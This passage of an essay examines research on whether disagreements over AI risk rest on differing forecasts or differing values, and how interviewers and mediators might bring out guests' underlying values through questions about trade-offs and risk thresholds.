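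The last result is the most relevant to AI, because an audience that hears two guests argue without stating their values is in a similar position. It also affects how far we can trust the podcast study. In Koçak and colleagues' earlier test, language models attributed conflicts to causal beliefs too often. People seem to have a similar tendency, so human reviewers might not notice if the podcast study's models made the same mistake. However, the tendency may be weaker outside the workplace, since people might expect two managers to argue about what works.

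Koçak and colleagues predicted that observers would expect moral disputes to be harder to resolve than causal ones, but their evidence is mixed. The first study found no difference. In a second, with 463 people, causal disputes seemed harder to settle, although the overall measure again showed no reliable difference. The researchers then measured the outcomes in more detail with 475 people, who expected moral disputes to cause more tension, dislike and avoidance, and to be less likely to end in agreement. Observers expected the worst outcomes from disputes that were both causal and moral.

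The effect of a disagreement may depend largely on whether the parties seem willing to listen. The effects of causal and moral disagreements no longer differed reliably once the researchers accounted for how open each manager seemed to the other's ideas.

Participants also suggested remedies. "Research" and "statistical data" came up only when the dispute was purely causal. "Mediation" came up for every kind of dispute except a purely moral one. Perhaps people thought a mediator could do little about a clash of values, but the analysis only identified common themes in their answers, and nobody tested whether the remedies would work.

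In the September 2026 version of the podcast study, Truong and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the daycare study, similarly recommend different methods for different kinds of disagreement. They think new evidence can update forecasts, and that research and critical tests can narrow causal disagreements. For disagreements about values and definitions, they suggest translation, reframing or negotiation.

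Koçak and colleagues also suggest, in a proposal they call possibly controversial, that a mediator could present a dispute as mainly causal, perhaps when its true source is unclear. They reason that people who think they face a clash of values may not try to resolve it. This approach could help two people who wrongly suspect each other of bad values. It would be a mistake with Anna and Ben, who would keep refining a forecast that cannot settle their dispute.

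### Learning that an opponent thinks differently

Revealing differences can also make people less willing to listen. Guilbeault and colleagues, in *Exposure to the Views of Opposing Others with Latent Cognitive Differences* (2023), recruited 1,000 people with management experience. Participants chose words they associated with "leader" and decided how to handle a difficult situation with a subordinate. After reading an argument from someone who had made the opposite decision, each participant could reconsider.

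The researchers varied whether the argument came from a person with similar or different word associations, and whether participants could see how far the associations overlapped. The table shows how many people changed their decision.

| | Writer with similar associations | Writer with different associations |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap hidden | 21% | 31% |
| Overlap visible | 32% | 24% |

When participants knew nothing about the writer, they found writers who thought differently from them more persuasive, probably because those arguments were newer to them. When they could see how much a writer's thinking overlapped with their own, they found writers who thought like them more persuasive, though this reversal was only marginally significant.

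The experiment is weaker evidence for keeping values hidden than it may seem. Averaged over both kinds of writer, about 26 percent of people changed their minds when the overlap was hidden and about 28 percent when it was visible. Seeing the overlap therefore changed whom people listened to, but did not make them less likely to change their minds overall. The differences also concerned the ideas people connected with a word, and the researchers chose the word lists so that participants' likes and dislikes would not affect the results.

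Participants also learned very little about the writer. They saw an overlap score and whether it was above or below average, but not what the writer thought or why. Learning that Ben wants to save people who are dying now would give someone a reason to take him seriously that the score would not give.

Labels may do more damage to persuasion. In an earlier version of the experiment, Guilbeault and colleagues told participants that the writer was the same type of manager as they were or a different type, using the meaningless names "Type-X" and "Type-Y". These labels did more than the overlap score to weaken the influence of people who thought differently. The nicknames "doomer" and "boomer", for pessimists and optimists about AI, could easily have the same effect.

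Hearing an opponent's actual reasons seems at least to reduce hostility. Stanley and colleagues found that it made people's impressions of their opponents less negative. Other researchers use the ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to describe her opponents' views so well that they would accept the description as their own. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) treat it as a measure of open-mindedness in *The Ideological Turing Test*. Petrova (2026) reports in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* that people generally did well, and that those who passed were less hostile to the other side. They may have been less hostile to begin with, so this doesn't show that practising the test would make anyone less hostile.

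People can understand each other's arguments and still disagree. The forecasters who spent eight weeks on AI risk could describe each other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly changed.

### Whether disputes over forecasts will harden

Truong and colleagues warn that disagreements about AI that now rest mainly on forecasts and causal models "may harden into conflicts of identity and value". Evidence that could have settled a dispute would then no longer settle it. This could happen without anyone changing their moral principles, if people came to treat a forecast as a sign of which side someone was on.

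Guilbeault and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which conservatives and liberals saw one another's judgements about climate change. Both groups became more accurate, and the gap between them closed. Displaying the logos of the two main American parties was enough to remove this benefit, even though the climate evidence was the same.

In 2023 Guilbeault and colleagues described AI regulation as too new or too nuanced to fit a recognised ideology. This is becoming less true in the United States. In 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, while President Trump promised not to stifle AI's growth. Voters can now adopt either politician's view on AI without knowing his reasons for it.

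But Americans had not split neatly by party over AI's dangers by the autumn of 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, most adults wanted AI kept under human control, and the parties differed more over other priorities, such as economic growth and the environment. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice had both signed the statement against superintelligence a year earlier.

These other priorities could divide people more sharply if people came to see them as moral issues. Jung and Clifford, who studied 21 values in a survey of Americans, argue that highly moralised values should contribute more to political polarisation because people regard moral claims as true for everyone. The experiments on hiring algorithms suggest one way this could happen. Campaigners who rely on moral condemnation may win support but also make their supporters less flexible.

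Some apparent hardening may be old differences becoming visible. Anna and Ben's values conflicted long before anyone introduced a bill, but they would have noticed only when they had to decide how to vote. An observer might then mistakenly conclude that politics had turned a technical dispute into a moral one. A clearer sign of hardening would be that people who once changed their recommendations when the evidence changed no longer did so.

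The podcast study's interviews run from April 2018 to March 2026, so researchers could apply one method to all of them as a partial test of whether the share of conflicts over values has grown. The higher share in the study's second version cannot show growth, because the researchers had changed their method.

### Questions that bring a value out

An interviewer who asks "What are your values?" will probably hear that the guest cares about humanity. Questions about choices are harder to answer without revealing what the guest values.

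| Question | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| If you and your opponent both put the chance of extinction at 2 percent, what would you want us to do? | Whether the dispute would survive agreement on the forecast |
| What would we lose by following your advice, and why is it worth losing? | How much of one value the guest would give up for another |
| Would your answer change if you knew that no more children would be born, whatever we did? | How much weight future generations carry |
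| Who is most likely to suffer, and what makes you think so? | Whether a moral disagreement rests on different beliefs about who is at risk |
| Who should decide, and would you accept a decision that went against you? | Who the guest thinks has the right to choose |

The opening question resembles the test that Truong and colleagues use to find root divergences. They rely on language models' guesses from a transcript, while an interviewer can ask the guest directly.

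The interviewer should try several probabilities, because people asked for a single threshold seem to make one up on the spot. In the extinction surveys, adding one question halved the typical answer. If a guest wants a pause at 10 percent, at 1 percent and at one in 10,000, her forecast matters little to her recommendation. If she wants one at 10 percent but not at 1 percent, the interviewer knows roughly where her limit lies and can ask why.

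Some guests will refuse to imagine a probability they find absurd. An optimist who thinks the chance of extinction is practically zero may fear that listeners will hear "2 percent" as a concession. The interviewer can ask instead about a danger he takes seriously, such as how much risk of an accidental pandemic he would accept from research that might cure cancer. His answer won't transfer exactly to AI, but it will show whether he objects to taking such risks at all or only disagrees with this forecast.

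The order of an interviewer's questions may matter too. The evidence on hidden differences suggests letting the audience hear each guest's argument before anyone labels the guests or says how far apart they are. The evidence on moral arguments suggests asking what a guest would give up before asking whether her opponent's position is wrong. These are guesses based on experiments on managers and hiring algorithms, but an interviewer loses little by following them.

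A moderator with both guests present can also ask each to explain the other's limit, and let the other correct the explanation. Anna might say that Ben accepts a 2 percent risk because he trusts the AI companies. Ben could reply that he doesn't trust them at all, and that he is thinking of patients who will die within ten years if new treatments come late. The moderator could then ask Anna whether she would let companies keep developing AI for medical research if they stopped trying to build superintelligence, and ask Ben how much slower progress on treatments would have to be before he refused the 2 percent risk.
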